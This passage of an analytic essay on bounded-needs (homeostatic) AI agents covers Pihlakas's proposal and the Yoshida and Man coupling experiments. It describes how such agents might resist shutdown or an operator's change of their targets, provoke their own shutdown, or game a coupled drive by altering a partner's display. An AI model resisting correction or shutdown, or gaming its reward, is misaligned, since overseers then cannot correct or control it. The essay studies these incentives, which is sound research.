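Pihlakas agrees that this could plausibly happen. He presents bounded needs as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and denies that an agent can delegate without consequences. He argues that the main agent stays responsible for its sub-agents, and that a properly built sub-agent would respect the main agent's other needs. Responsibility is what the designer should demand of the agent, but it doesn't by itself motivate the agent. Damage to the agent's other needs does, but only if the agent foresees the damage and has a need that registers it.

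Another comment sensibly supports the approach only for agents with roughly human intelligence, speed and opportunities, which excludes agents that can make many copies of themselves.

### Shutdown and changed targets

Pihlakas also expects an agent with bounded needs to be easier to correct, because it assumes its targets may change and so doesn't plan indefinitely ahead. Once it has met its needs, it has no strong reason to prevent new ones.

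But an agent that needs energy or an intact body may have a reason to resist shutdown. The strength of that reason depends on how the designer scores the time after shutdown. The table assumes that the agent otherwise receives a penalty at each step for its current deviations.

| Score after shutdown | Agent that has met its needs | Badly deprived agent |
|---|---|---|
| energy counts as zero | resists | resists if it could otherwise do better |
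| levels count as frozen | is nearly indifferent | resists if it could otherwise recover |
| penalties stop | is nearly indifferent | may gain from shutdown and try to provoke it |

Bounded needs permit indifference to shutdown but don't guarantee it. Pihlakas suggests adding needs such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, which would act as a partial off switch. With equal weights and squared penalties, however, an agent would still give up one unit of agreeableness to remove an energy deficit of 4, because this adds 1 to its total penalty and removes 16. Giving agreeableness absolute priority would prevent this trade, but Pihlakas warns that a top-ranked objective can cause extreme losses in lower-ranked ones.

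Changing a target raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent is at its target of 100 and its operator wants to lower the target to 50. A level of 50 would have no penalty under the new target, but it has a penalty of 2,500 under the current one, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Smith and colleagues (2021) discuss having an agent judge every action by its current objectives so that it doesn't gain by rewriting them, but this safeguard also gives the agent a reason to resist changes by its operator.

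Pihlakas avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent accepts new targets, and he says the details still need working out and testing. Muraven expects changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail. He counts this resistance to change as part of the design's stability, but the resistance would make a mistaken goal very hard to correct.

An unmet need can also make an agent less cooperative. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such an agent to a hungry dog, which may work harder for a trainer who has food but is less inclined to help when it is out of the trainer's sight or finds spilled food. An unreachable target would leave the agent with a permanently unmet need. If the penalty is the square of the deficit, raising a need from 20 units below its target to 19 is worth 20² − 19², or 39, while completely removing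 a deficit of 5 in another need is worth only 25. Pihlakas recognizes this danger and says some needs may have to be abandoned.

### When one agent's need affects another

A designer can also make someone else's condition one of the agent's own needs. Yoshida and Man (2024) tested this in three simulated worlds in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. In the simplest, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh, one agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

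Yoshida and Man compared four possessors. One knew only its own energy level, and one could also observe its partner's. A third couldn't observe its partner but had a *coupled* drive:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth possessor had both the observation and the coupling. Only the two with coupling learned to keep both agents alive. The one that couldn't see its partner passed food very often, while the one with both passed it more selectively, when its partner's energy was low.

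*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives numbers that show why observing a partner wasn't enough to make an agent pass its food. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. When the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy, eating keeps its own energy high for certain. Passing the food gives it a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing in return, however clearly it sees its partner's distress. With coupling, it gains half of the partner's improvement, or 1.47. For an agent looking one step ahead, any coupling weight above 0.1 makes passing worthwhile.

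The possessor also has no selfish reason to keep its partner alive, because the partner never does anything for it. In the third world, both agents could move, collect food and feed each other, and an accident could immobilize either one. Uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. Accidents occurred only about once per 1,000 steps for the pair, so these agents may have had too few chances to learn that a living partner is useful.

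### Learning to read a partner's state

In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man removed the possessor's direct access to its partner's energy level. A fixed formula converted each agent's energy into five displayed numbers, which stood in for a facial expression. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own display, then applied what it had learned to its partner's display.

They tested this in a five-cell corridor, with the food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% intervals. Where the possessor observed its partner, the figures are for the version that received the decoded energy level.

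| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| observes its partner | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| is coupled to its partner | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so the possessor that only observed gave little or no effective help. The coupled possessors clearly helped. Even an untrained decoder extended survival, which Yoshida and Man had not expected and can't yet fully explain.

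The method assumes that both agents express their needs in the same way. A robot that used its own expressions to interpret a person's could easily be wrong. Coupling an agent's drive to what its partner displays also creates a loophole, because the agent could lower that drive by changing the display without improving the partner's condition.

Helping took little time in this corridor, since each agent needs one piece of food about every 33 steps and the possessor can feed both in about 12. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested a different type of agent and again found that coupling led to helping, while observation alone changed nothing. Switching off the coupling or shuffling the partner's signal stopped the helping. When the agents used energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

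These experiments are good evidence that the coupling caused the helping. The result is less surprising than the word "empathy" makes it sound, because coupling rewards an agent for improving its partner's condition. Each agent in Yoshida and Man's worlds has only one need of its own, and none of the three studies tests copying, shutdown or unlimited hoarding. The studies therefore don't test the main objections to Pihlakas's argument.

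### From a formula to a trained system

The ten-unit example shows by arithmetic that a formula designed with targets and squared penalties ranks moderate outcomes above extreme ones. Whether a trained system behaves according to that ranking is a separate, empirical question.

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents learned roughly what their reward favoured, but in very simple worlds. The language models in *BioBlue* often overshot the targets described in their prompts. Those models had not been trained on the task's reward, so their failures are evidence against relying on a prompt, but much weaker evidence about training with bounded rewards.

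A commenter on Pihlakas's post suggests giving a model about five different tasks at once during reinforcement learning, so that it has to divide its time between them. The commenter hopes it would learn to move on once it has done a task thoroughly. To test the safety claim, researchers could train one copy of a model with a plain sum of rewards and another with targets, then give both copies surplus resources, a way to delegate work and notice of a shutdown. If the copy trained with targets stopped at them but hoarded resources, delegated work and resisted shutdown as much as the other, it would have learned moderation in its tasks without becoming safer.
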